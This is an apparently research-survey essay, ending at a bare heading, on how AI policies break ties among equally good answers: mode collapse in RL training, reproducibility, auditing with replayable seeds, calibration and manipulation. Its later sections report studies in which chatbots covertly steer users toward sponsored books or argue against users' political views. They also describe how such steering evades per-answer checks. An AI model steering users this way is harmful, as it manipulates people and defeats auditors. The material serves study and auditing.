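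### Training for an even spread over correct answers

Lochab and colleagues build evenness into the objective itself. For each prompt, their method, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (UCPO), maximises:

log Z − w · KL(u‖q)

Z is the total probability of correct answers, q is the policy's distribution among them, u is the even distribution, and w is a positive weight. The first term is highest when every answer is correct, and the penalty is zero only when q equals u, so the only optimum is to spread all the probability evenly over the correct answers.

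KL(u‖q) counts every correct answer equally. KL(q‖u) has the same minimum, but its gradient weights each answer by its current probability, so rare answers would have little influence.

The actual updates rely on sampled answers. Suppose a group of eight names A five times and B, D and E once each. GRPO gives each of the seven correct answers equal credit, so A gets 71% of the total and D gets 14%. At w = 0.2, the setting in the main experiments, UCPO gives A 59% and D 28%. A still gains more than D, so the update at this setting slows A's growth but doesn't reverse it. In the 20-output test, larger values of w kept the correct outputs closer to equally likely without making incorrect ones more likely.

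UCPO can't give credit to an answer that is missing from the group. It also does nothing when all eight answers are correct, because there is no credit to redistribute. It therefore has the least effect on easy prompts, where ties are likely to be most common.

Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 mathematics problems and tested them on five sets of competition problems. *Pass@K* is the percentage of problems for which at least one of K sampled answers is correct.

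| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.75 | 39.71 | 74.81 | 78.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.38 | 47.62 | 79.69 | 83.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.05 | 33.94 | 68.37 | 73.19 |

These are averages over five sets, some of them small. For the 1.5B model, eight extra problems solved on the three smallest sets account for 3.2 of the 3.46 points gained at Pass@64. UCPO beat the best rival method by only 0.2 to 0.8 points. Some of the rivals increase variety without aiming for evenness, so the results are better evidence that preventing collapse helps than that an even spread does.

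### What evenness costs a user who sees one answer

Pass@64 matters to someone who can generate 64 answers and check them all. Pass@1 matters more to a user who sees one answer, and it fell by 2 points for the smallest model and barely changed for the other two. On the DeepSeek 7B model, one rival method scored higher than UCPO at Pass@1 (48.77 versus 47.62) but lower at Pass@64.

In theory, spreading probability evenly over correct answers loses nothing, because Z stays the same. But a model has to attempt a method rather than pick from a list of correct answers, and it may be worse at the less familiar methods. If it succeeds 90% of the time with a common method and 60% with a rare one, its overall success rate is 87% when it uses the common method nine times in ten and 75% when it uses each half the time.

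Variety helps on problems where the common method fails. If only a rare method works and the model tries it 1% of the time, at least one of 64 attempts will use it in 47% of cases. If the model tries it 10% of the time, that rises to 99.9%. Someone still has to recognise the correct answer among the 64, which is easy with an automatic checker but hard for most advice.

Under pass-or-fail rewards, an even spread can also leave users worse off in ways the reward doesn't measure. Suppose all four restaurants meet the user's requirements, but diners who go to A, B, C and D enjoy their meals 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. Always naming A would please 90% of users, the base model's proportions with E removed would please about 86%, and an even spread would please 75%. If diners liked all four equally, an even spread would please as many users as any other. The loss from evening out the base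 model's choices depends on how closely its proportions track differences in quality that the reward leaves out.

### Where the diagnoses conflict

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, make the most sweeping claim. They argue that maximising expected reward leads to collapse even with perfect exploration and no sampling noise. For a softmax policy with a separate adjustable score for each outcome, they prove that plain gradient training changes the ratio between outcomes *i* and *j* at the rate:

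d/dt log (p_i/p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

Here *p* is an outcome's probability and *a* is its reward minus the average reward. All the open restaurants have the same *a*, which equals the probability of naming E, so the rate for A and D is that probability multiplied by the gap between A's and D's probabilities. An existing lead therefore widens even without sampling noise. If training starts from the base model and follows the exact gradient, A has about 85% of the probability by the time E has fallen to 1%, and about 95% when E has fallen to 0.1%.

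An exactly even start would stay even under this equation, so noise is needed to create the first lead. The conclusion also depends on the update rule. Training could instead multiply the probability of every open restaurant by the same factor, which would reduce E's share and keep the others in the same proportions. The abstract describes such a rule, in which the log-ratio of two options' probabilities changes in proportion to the difference in their rewards. Under that rule, the ratio between exactly tied options would not change. The abstract and the theorem are therefore inconsistent about ties, and the claim that collapse happens under any algorithm is too strong.

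Plyusov and colleagues' simulation also seems to contradict it. With 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct, groups of 131,072 samples preserved nearly all the probability that correct actions had at the start. Part of the disagreement is that they measure how much of the original probability belongs to actions that haven't lost any, so one action can gain probability without lowering the measure as long as the others don't lose any. With so many correct actions, most of the gaps between them are also tiny, so any drift is slow.

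Sinha and colleagues' remedy, *inverse probability scaling*, divides each reward by the outcome's frequency in the group. If A and D have equal rewards and A appears five times in a group and D once, the five A answers together receive the same reward as the single D answer. In theory, each outcome's probability becomes proportional to its reward, so outcomes with equal rewards become equally likely.

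They tested this on reasoning tasks with a known list of valid answers, measuring the share of the list that each trained model produced. The share rose from 16% to 44% for inferring causes, from 32% to 90% for reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 10% to 61% for a task about genetic interactions. These are the largest gains reported for any of the methods. But the share for inferring causes ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the group size and on a limit on how much the method can scale up rare rewards.

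Making probability proportional to reward is risky when bad replies get even a small reward. If four good replies each got a reward of 1 and a million poor ones each got 0.001, the poor replies together would be 250 times as likely as the good ones. The method suits tasks where wrong answers get exactly zero reward.

The remedies are hard to compare across papers. Sinha and colleagues tested theirs against the same standard algorithm as GX-Chen and colleagues, on a molecule task with the same name and threshold. The standard algorithm found one good molecule in Sinha's paper and 5,433 in GX-Chen's, so the set-ups must have differed greatly.

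Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that a policy can settle on one good region and ignore others because standard training in effect minimises the KL divergence KL(policy‖target). Minimising KL(target‖policy) instead, they argue, would make the policy cover all the good regions. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this contrast applies mainly to policies too simple to match the target. A single bell curve can't match a target with two peaks, so it has to cover one peak or stretch over both. A policy that can set all five restaurant probabilities freely can match the target exactly, which makes both divergences zero. They conclude that for flexible models, the shape of the target matters more than which divergence is minimised.

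Li and colleagues' method penalises the squared differences between the policy and a target that favours higher-scoring answers within each group. On hard optimisation problems, such as finding short routes, it raised a measure of solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9% with text and from 38.4% to 43.1% with images. Some solutions to these problems are better than others, so the gains show the value of searching widely but provide little evidence about how to choose between ties.

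An earlier post by Turner and Einhorn, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, concerns unequal rewards. In its example, "wedding" earns 1 and "party" earns 0.5, and training keeps strengthening "wedding" without limit. The post proposes an update that stops once the policy reflects the size of the difference in reward. In a small game this prevented collapse, but the policy sometimes seemed to drift toward choosing evenly regardless of reward. In a footnote, Turner writes that later evidence made him think training on human feedback contributed less to mode collapse than he had believed.

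These explanations fit different set-ups. Lochab and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so an uneven KL target can't explain their collapse. In a penalised model, the target is enough to explain a final split near 70:20:8:2, but something else has contributed if the model ends with 99% on A. This doesn't show that the remedy should be evenness. Lochab and colleagues mention another 2026 method, LAD, that also prevents the drift, by preserving the previous policy's proportions among correct answers.

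Removing the reference model has worked badly. In Çağatan and Akgün's maximum-entropy experiments, the larger and smaller models drifted about equally far from their starting points, but only the larger one learned to exploit the reward. *SAGE* tries to avoid both problems by keeping the KL penalty but reshaping the reference to encourage less common lines of reasoning where several seem plausible.

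### Sameness in writing and advice

Most of this evidence comes from tasks whose answers can be checked. The best-known study of open-ended requests is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected real requests and many human preference ratings. It found that individual models repeat themselves and that different models give similar answers. If so, a user who asks a second chatbot for a new idea may get the same idea again.

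*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examines three of the original study's main results. The study's leading example was that models' metaphors about time fall into two clusters, but several methods of analysis contradicted this. The study also judged similarity against responses to unrelated prompts, which is a weak comparison because any two answers to the same question have something in common. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably increased the measured diversity, which undercuts the original conclusion that the solution has to come from training. They leave open whether the hivemind effect is real.

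*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports a simpler test. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, an 8-billion-parameter model gave 18 different shades. With a prompting method that uses random strings, it gave 16, so not every prompting method helps. After training with a new method, MoDA, it gave 40.

MoDA gives the model six numbered roles and rewards each role's answer for differing from the most similar of the other five. An answer gets this bonus only if it passes a quality threshold based on the original model's answers to the same prompt. Average accuracy on general tests rose by 10.3 percentage points over the starting model, so the added variety didn't visibly reduce accuracy there. Leaving out the role instruction gives the model's standard behaviour, which suits factual questions and users who want one good answer. But MoDA rewards answers for being far apart, which isn't the same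 as choosing evenly. Six very different suggestions could earn the full bonus even if the model never gave the many good ones in between.

Among studies of advice, the restaurant study by Chen, Weng and Moro is still the closest to the dinner example. It found heavy concentration but did not test whether a more even spread would have made users happier.

### An experiment beyond mathematics

Researchers could test this without training a new model. They could collect several hundred requests for advice or short pieces of writing and draw 200 answers to each from one base model. People would then decide which answers were acceptable and group those that made essentially the same suggestion. The researchers could use these groups to build three policies: one that always chooses from the largest group, one that keeps the base model's proportions, and one that chooses evenly among the groups.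 Because every policy would draw on the same answers, differences in the results would come from the proportions and not from side effects of training.

Users would rate one answer without knowing which policy had chosen it, and could then ask for another. If about 80% of users were satisfied with the first answer, detecting a drop to 78% would take roughly 6,400 ratings per policy. The researchers would also record whether users found something they liked within three requests, and how many users received the same suggestion.

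The most informative comparison is between the even policy and the base proportions, since both avoid collapse. Evenness would be justified if it helped more users find a good answer within three requests than the base proportions did, without making the first answer noticeably worse. If the base proportions did just as well, developers would only need to stop training from exaggerating them.

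## Predictability and calibration

A policy can make a chatbot's next suggestion easy to predict but the split of its suggestions over many users hard to predict, or the reverse. The table shows what an observer can predict about the dinner suggestions, assuming each one is an independent draw. The last column gives a range that would hold about 95% of the time.

| What the observer knows | Uncertainty per suggestion | Best guess is right | Users out of 1,000 sent to D |
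|---|---|---|---|
| The policy always names A | 0 bits | 100% | 0 |
| The policy spreads evenly over A to D | 2 bits | 25% | 223 to 277 |
| The policy keeps the base proportions, E removed | 1.23 bits | 70% | 11 to 29 |
| The policy always names the same open restaurant, but not which one | 2 bits once, then 0 | 25% once, then 100% | 0 or 1,000 |

If an AI spreads its suggestions evenly over four equally acceptable restaurants, someone who knows this can't predict where the next diner will go, but can tell restaurant D to expect about 250 of every 1,000. If the AI instead suggests the same restaurant every time, someone who knows this but not which restaurant it is can predict every suggestion after seeing the first. Ten suggestions then carry 2 bits of surprise in total, compared with 20 for the even spread, but until the first one arrives, D may get everybody or nobody.

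The observer can use that first suggestion to predict the policy's choice only in the same situation. "Dinner for two" and "a table for two tonight" are different inputs to a language model, and a policy that never randomises can still suggest A for one and C for the other. If ten wordings each have a fixed choice and those choices are unrelated, the observer still faces up to 20 bits of surprise.

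### The policy cliff

A fixed choice can also change when developers retrain the model. Xu proves that a tiny change in reward can flip such a choice. Xu starts with a policy that takes the first of two tied actions, adds a small amount ε to the second action's value, and then derives a reward function that produces exactly these values. However small ε is, the second action is now the only best one, so the policy has to switch to it completely.

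Choosing evenly among the top-scoring actions is still sensitive to small errors in the scores. If m actions tie and one then scores slightly higher, its probability jumps from 1/m to 1. With the four open restaurants, three quarters of the probability shifts to one restaurant. An even spread is stable only when scores are coarse enough, such as pass or fail, that small errors don't change them.

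Suppose a reward model scores A at 0.800 and B at 0.801, and an update swaps the scores. The policies respond as follows.

| Policy | Chance of A before | Chance of A at an exact tie | Chance of A after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the top score | 0% | 0% or 100% | 100% |
| Spread evenly over the top scores | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 49.75% | 50% | 50.25% |
| KL-regularised, β = 0.1, base odds 3.5 to 1 | 77.6% | 77.8% | 78.0% |

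Both regularised policies shift gradually. For the softmax policy, Xu gives an upper limit on the share of probability that can move:

shift ≤ (largest change in any reward) / [2τ · (1 − γ)]

Here γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. It is 0 for a one-off choice, so the limit in the example is 0.001/0.2, or half a percentage point, almost exactly the actual change. The guarantee is weaker for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, the same change in reward could shift up to 50 percentage points of probability between actions. Probabilities also respond more sharply to reward at low temperatures. At τ = 0.001, the same change would raise A's chance from 27% to 73%.

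The flip barely lowers the reward, because a slight change in the rewards changes the best achievable value only slightly. But it harms predictability and anything users care about that the reward leaves out. Xu adds that a softmax policy's output may be less distinctive, and that the slightly worse answers it keeps may contain flaws that the reward doesn't capture.

A designer could instead spread choices evenly over all actions within 0.01 of the top score. This removes the sudden change in probabilities at a tie but creates one at the edge of the margin. If B scores 0.0099 below A, it gets half the probability, but if it scores 0.0101 below, it gets none.

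Xu looked for such jumps in a 72-billion-parameter model trained with three reward models, for safety, human values and general quality. Slightly changing the safety reward model altered the trained model's results on a range of safety and values tests, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. Xu compared single trained models, and acknowledges that results commonly vary from one training run to the next. The experiment shows that large changes in results can follow small changes in training, but it can't show that a tie caused them.

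### The cost of checking

Suppose a developer says that a model splits its suggestions 50/50 between A and B, and an auditor suspects that the true split is 60/40. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of samples needed is about:

n = [(1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.6 · 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm limit and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. Smaller leanings take many more samples to detect, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. A 55/45 split takes about 780 samples and a 51/49 split about 19,600.

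Checking a fixed rule takes fewer samples than checking an even spread. If the developer says the model always names A, a single B disproves the claim. A model that breaks the rule 10% of the time has an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 16 samples, and the test never wrongly flags a model that follows the rule.

An auditor of a 50/50 policy can't always save effort by combining different kinds of request, because opposite biases can cancel out. A model that picks A 60% of the time for lunch and 40% of the time for dinner looks even when the results are combined. Testing 1,000 kinds of request separately would take about 194,000 samples, compared with 16,000 for a fixed rule. An auditor who can read the model's probabilities directly can skip the sampling for short answers, but many commercial systems do not reveal those probabilities.

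Even the company that runs a model can fail to notice errors in its output distribution. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen. The bug degraded the model's answers for weeks before anyone found it, sometimes putting Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts.

### Replaying a random choice

Software usually makes random choices with a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a sequence that looks random. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so an auditor who has the seed can repeat the choice.

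Most modern systems for running language models use a method called the Gumbel-Max trick. It takes the model's score for each option, adds random noise multiplied by the temperature, and selects the highest total. Log-probabilities can serve as the scores. With the base proportions and a temperature of 1, one seed might give:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −0.36 | −1.61 | −2.53 | −3.91 |
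| Noise from the seed | 0.20 | 1.90 | −0.30 | 0.80 |
| Total | −0.16 | 0.29 | −2.83 | −3.11 |

This seed selects B, and will do so every time. Over many seeds, the choices come out in the proportions 70:20:8:2.

Karvonen and colleagues use this to check whether a company is running the model it advertises. The verifier feeds the finished text through a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the seed should have selected at each point. This is typically several times faster than generating the text, because the copy can process all the tokens at once. Over 98% of tokens match exactly, and where they differ, usually only two or three alternatives are plausible. The method could detect from 300 tokens whether a company had compressed the model to save money. With a small Llama model, it needed a few thousand tokens to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. With a larger model,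 differences between graphics chips made such a small change harder to detect.

With a shared seed, an auditor can check a random policy almost as easily as a fixed rule. If the developer has secretly moved from 50/50 to 60/40, replaying the draws with the stated odds will give a different answer about 10% of the time. The auditor needs about 16 replays to find a mismatch, rather than 194 samples, though the check must allow for some numerical noise. The developer must not be able to choose the seed afterwards, because they could try seeds until one selects A and still pass the check.

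Seeds can also make a policy predictable in both senses. If the system derives the seed from a user's account, that user gets the same restaurant every time, while users overall still divide evenly among the four. The system would have to use the seed to pick from a list of restaurants, because using it to generate the wording of a reply could give a different result whenever the request changed.

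### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

A model often gives different replies to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where it should always take the most likely token. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 test by the company Thinking Machines Lab, in which 1,000 runs of one large model at temperature zero gave 80 different outputs.

The same prompt can produce different replies because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result slightly. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that slight change can determine which ranks first, which is a small-scale version of a policy cliff. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The replies can differ from that token on. *Stochastic CHAOS*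 (2026) illustrates the problem with a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and either eggs or butter, depending on the run.

The order of addition changes because servers process many users' requests together. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab's conclusion that outputs vary mainly because the load on the server varies, which changes how many requests go into each batch. A diner could therefore get a different restaurant recommendation because more or fewer people were using the service. This is an unhelpful way to break a tie, since the result is neither a stable choice nor a draw from a known distribution.

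Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by running four models on 12 combinations of graphics chip, number of chips and batch size, always at temperature zero. With BF16, a common number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both kinds of variation disappeared on that test and nearly disappeared on the others. Models that did not write out long reasoning varied much less, by 2 points or less.

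Another remedy, found by Thinking Machines Lab, is to make the calculation independent of batch size. This gives identical outputs as long as the model, software and hardware stay the same, though *Stochastic CHAOS* notes that such fixes have a drawback. Yuan and colleagues recommend two options for researchers who test models. They can make a distribution reproducible by sampling at random many times and reporting the average with error bars, or make a single output reproducible by running once at temperature zero with 32-bit numbers.

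### Doubt or several right answers

A model may spread its probability over four answers because it doesn't know which is right, or because all four are right. If it gives 0.25 to each of four restaurants, the entropy is 2 bits whether the request was for the city's oldest restaurant or for any open one. A sampled answer may be right only one time in four for the first request, but it is right every time for the second if all four are open.

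For a question with one right answer, a model's output probabilities can be calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. This is impossible for a question with four right answers, because each would need a probability of 100% and the probabilities can't add up to more than 100%.

Spreading probability evenly over the acceptable answers makes the understatement worse. If a model keeps the base proportions, the answer a user sees has an average probability of 0.54 (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.08² + 0.02²). With an even spread over the same four answers, it is 0.25, and with 100 acceptable answers it would be 0.01. A safeguard that flagged every answer with a probability below 0.3 would flag every evenly spread answer in both cases, although none was wrong.

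Always giving one answer creates the opposite problem. The output probability is 1, which is correct for the open restaurants but far too confident if the model has just picked one of four guesses about the oldest restaurant.

*Semantic entropy* is a well-known attempt to separate real doubt from harmless variety. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues introduced the version tested in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) to find answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. It works as follows:

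1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do in reply to a question about France's capital.
3. Add up the probability of each group and calculate the entropy over the groups.

High semantic entropy is a sign that the answer may be wrong. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for ordinary entropy, which counts every wording as a different answer, and would be 50% for guessing.

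A model that repeats the same mistake ten times has a semantic entropy of zero, and Farquhar and colleagues say the method doesn't help with such consistent errors. *Semantic Energy* (2025) attributes these failures to the limits of entropy as a measure of uncertainty. The method can also group answers incorrectly. In one case it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as conflicting dates for a launch. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives the similar example of "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century", where the first implies the second but not the reverse.

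The most important weakness for ties is that different right answers go into different groups. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests this with 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer, one asks for any of several right answers, such as either of the two main factions in the English Civil War, and one is too vague to answer. The paper tests 16 measures of uncertainty on five models and scores each measure on how well it identifies the answers to reject, with 0 for rejecting at random and 1 for a perfect ranking.

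| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, with vague questions mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Probability of the exact text | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

On average, all 16 measures did worse when several answers were right, though some improved slightly for two of the models. A smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, using only measures that don't need output probabilities, found the same decline. Vague questions caused the opposite error. The models nearly always settled on one interpretation and answered consistently, so they seemed confident when they should have asked what the user meant.

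The system therefore needs a measure of confidence that doesn't rely on the spread of its answers. One option is to turn the suggestion into a question with a single right answer. After naming A, the system can estimate the probability that A is open, which doesn't depend on how it chose between A and D. Farquhar and colleagues tested a related method, in which the model evaluates whether its own answer is true. This method scored 70% at identifying wrong answers, lower than semantic entropy, but seemed to improve with larger models. A developer who trains a model to spread its answers evenly should plan a separate check like this.

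### Whether models sample the distributions they state

A published distribution is useful only if the model follows it. Arabi, Smith and Yadav tested this in *Sample What You Say* (2026), mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model trained to follow instructions. They described a distribution and asked for one draw. For five of six common families of distribution, the model correctly named the family and its parameters at least 90% of the time. But when they described a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005, the model gave heads a probability of 0.678.

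The error is the share of probability in the wrong place, minus the error that chance alone would cause in the same number of draws. A perfect sampler scores 0. On five families held out of training, the untrained model scored 0.589, and larger untrained models were no better. Adjusting the temperature separately for each target, with knowledge of the right answer, reduced the error only to 0.478. Asking the model to list answers with their probabilities reduced it to 0.518. Both methods start from the model's existing probabilities, which were wrong.

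Arabi and colleagues then trained the model with a reward for each answer of:

2 · (target probability − share of the other answers in the group that are the same)

Suppose the target is an even spread over A to D, and a group of eight answers names A five times, B twice and D once. For each A, four of the other seven answers are also A, so the reward is 2 × (0.25 − 4/7), or about −0.64. The reward is about 0.21 for each B and 0.5 for the D. Training therefore moves probability from the overused answer to the rarer ones. Giving the whole group a single score for its closeness to the target would not work, because the training algorithm, GRPO, uses only differences in reward within a group.

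| Error by type of target | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Training targets, leaving out one family | 0.477 | 0.101 |
| New parameters, same families | 0.483 | 0.161 |
| New families | 0.589 | 0.376 |

The training took about an hour on one graphics chip and left scores on two general tests almost unchanged. Training the model directly on the target probabilities gave an error of 0.406 on the new families, but lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 51% to 28%. In another experiment, with survey opinions and coloured balls in an urn, the new method removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts and lowered the score on a general knowledge test by about 2 points.

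One task resembles spreading choices evenly over a set of acceptable actions. The model read a list of parents and children and had to name one pair of siblings at random, which required working out which pairs were valid. Training removed 35% of the error in one run and 39% in another. Most of the error remained, even though the rule was simple and the valid pairs were easy to check. All this training used one small model, so larger models may learn more.

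Ordinary assistant training seems to make models worse at choosing randomly. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared base versions of Llama 3.1 with four versions that had gone through further training. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers per model. The base models' answers were not perfectly even, but the answers from most of the further-trained versions were at least about ten times further from even and strongly favored 7. Meta's own trained version gave 7 most of the time.

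When asked for ten numbers in a row, the trained versions used the numbers more evenly, but largely by avoiding repeats. Their lists most often contained no repeats, whereas a random list most often has three. In a hide-and-seek game against an opponent that knew the model's probabilities, the larger base model escaped 75.5% of the time and Meta's trained version 31%. A model that chose each hiding place with equal probability would have escaped about 86% of the time.

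These results come from models from 2024 and earlier, but they suggest that telling a model to choose evenly is not enough. It is more reliable to have the model list the acceptable options and have an ordinary random number generator pick one. The generator's odds are exact, its seed can be recorded, and the model's bias towards 7 or restaurant A no longer matters, provided the list is complete.

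### Stable acts or stable distributions

Developers have published little guidance on this choice. In its Model Spec of February 2025, OpenAI asked for variety in conversation and a more mechanical style when other software reads the output. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not anyone is testing it. A random policy can do this by keeping its odds the same in both cases. Anthropic also warns that copies of a model make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound. Neither document sets a rule for dividing probability among equally good answers.

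Researchers could plant faults in AI systems to test which way of choosing makes them easiest for auditors to detect. They would take 100 kinds of request, each with two equally good answers, and build three systems. The first would follow a published fixed rule, the second would follow a published 50/50 split, and the third would use the same split with random seeds that auditors can use to replay its choices. In ten kinds of request, the researchers would secretly shift 10 percentage points of probability to a sponsored answer. With 20 queries for each kind, an auditor should catch a given fault about 88% of the time under the fixed rule and only 13% under the plain split. With replay, the figure should return to nearly 88%, unless numerical noise or poor record-keeping makes the replay inaccurate. None of these tests would reveal a fixed rule that favoured the sponsor from the start, so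 auditors would also need to know the reason for the rule.

The user comparison should last several months, because consistency matters most to people who come back. Some users would get the same answer as everyone else, some would get a new random answer each time, and some would have a personal seed, which keeps each user's answer the same over time but lets it differ from other users' answers. The researchers would record how well people predicted the next answer, whether they checked important answers more or less carefully, and whether they minded when a friend got a different one. If people relied on getting the same answer again but didn't care what others got, personal seeds would meet their needs and still give auditors a stable distribution to check. If people needed to agree with one another, as friends arranging to meet do, only a shared fixed rule would be enough.

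## Resistance to manipulation

Any rule for choosing among acceptable answers can leave room for manipulation. A developer can use the choice to push users toward a sponsor or an opinion, an outsider can learn the rule and exploit it, and a user can keep asking until they get the answer they want.

### Steering users through acceptable answers

A chatbot can steer people without ever giving an unacceptable answer. If restaurant A pays the developer and the chatbot always recommends A, every diner still gets an open restaurant that meets their requirements, so a pass-or-fail check of each answer would not detect the steering.

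The closest experiment to this case is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 people chose an e-book with the help of either a search engine or a chatbot. The experimenters secretly labelled a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so sponsored books were no better on average than the rest, and people choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants tried to identify the books the system had promoted. The last column gives the average share of their guesses that were right, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

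| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine lists them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argues for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argues for them, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argues for them and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

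The order of the books alone had little effect. The chatbots steered people mostly through wording, and the best predictor of success was how they described the books they were not promoting, either adding caveats or giving them only a few flat phrases. Spreading recommendations evenly over titles would not prevent this, because a chatbot can name four restaurants equally often and still make only one of them sound appealing.

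The people the chatbots steered were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, so most of them probably lost little, as we would expect if many of the books suited them equally well. The steering more clearly harmed the sellers of the other books. When participants learned of the steering, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, so some did object to the steering itself.

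On questions of opinion, the equally acceptable actions are often different framings. Suppose a user asks whether a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, is a good idea. The AI could give either of two equally good and accurate answers, one emphasizing the benefits and the other the costs. If the two answers shift opinion equally far in opposite directions, giving each half the time leaves the average opinion unchanged, but each user's opinion still moves toward the framing they received.

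If an AI chooses between two framings independently and evenly each time, someone who asks often will see a roughly balanced mix. After 100 answers, one framing will have appeared on average about 8 more times than the other, compared with 100 more times under a fixed framing. Seeding the choice by user account would remove this benefit, because the user would get the same framing every time. A single answer that covers both sides avoids the imbalance.

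*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people that tested how far covert slant can move them. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from zero, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was detectable but only a tenth as large as the open one.

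One reason is that the subject rarely came up, and 40% of the covert group never encountered it. The covert messages were also short, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. Length may matter a good deal. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and professional canvassers, mainly by supplying more information more quickly.

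Framing had a larger effect when users were already discussing the subject. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to talk to the chatbot about social media. A favourable framing moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations compared with a balanced one, about half the effect of the open conversation on basic income. Book buyers are in a similar position because they have asked for a recommendation and may not care much which suitable book they get. Someone who asks for a dinner suggestion is probably easier to steer than someone who mentions politics in passing.

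The covert chatbot argued for a basic income with opponents and against it with supporters, so an audit of its average slant could have missed this. Velez and colleagues suggest comparing a chatbot's replies to the same prompts over time. An auditor would also have to vary the information the chatbot has about the user. A chatbot cannot target users this way if its choice of framing does not depend on the user. A fixed framing, an even spread or any other constant proportions would ensure that, as would breaking ties without regard to the consequences.

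### Matching pennies

An outsider who can predict a choice may be able to profit from it. The standard illustration is *matching pennies*, a game in which two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal it. One player wins a penny if the coins match, and the other wins a penny if they differ.

Suppose an AI system wants the coins to differ and shows heads with probability p. An opponent who knows p will always show the likelier side, and so will win with probability max(p, 1 − p). The system's expected gain per round, in pennies, is:

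1 − 2 · max(p, 1 − p)

Against an opponent who knows its policy, a system that always shows the same side loses a penny every round. If it shows one side with probability 0.7, it loses 0.4 of a penny per round on average, and if it tosses a fair coin, it breaks even. No other probability does as well, so tossing a fair coin is its best protection.

Suppose an AI system has time to check one of four equally suspicious accounts each night, and a thief who knows its policy will use one of them. If the system always checks account A, the thief uses another account and never gets caught. If it checks the accounts with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%, the thief uses the last one and gets caught 2% of the time. If it chooses each account with equal probability, it catches the thief 25% of the time, whichever account he uses.

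An even mixture is best here only because the stakes are equal. Suppose instead that the thief could take $3,000 from one account or $1,000 from another. If the system checks each account half the time, he can expect $1,500 by using the larger one. If it checks the larger account with probability x and the smaller one otherwise, he can expect 3,000 · (1 − x) dollars from the larger account and 1,000 · x from the smaller. These amounts are equal at x = 3/4, where he can expect only $750 from either. Any other x would let him expect more than $750 from one of the accounts.

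The system must also keep each random choice secret until the thief has acted. Recording the random seed lets an auditor replay the choice later, but a thief who got the seed in advance could predict every check.

### How sellers influence AI shopping agents

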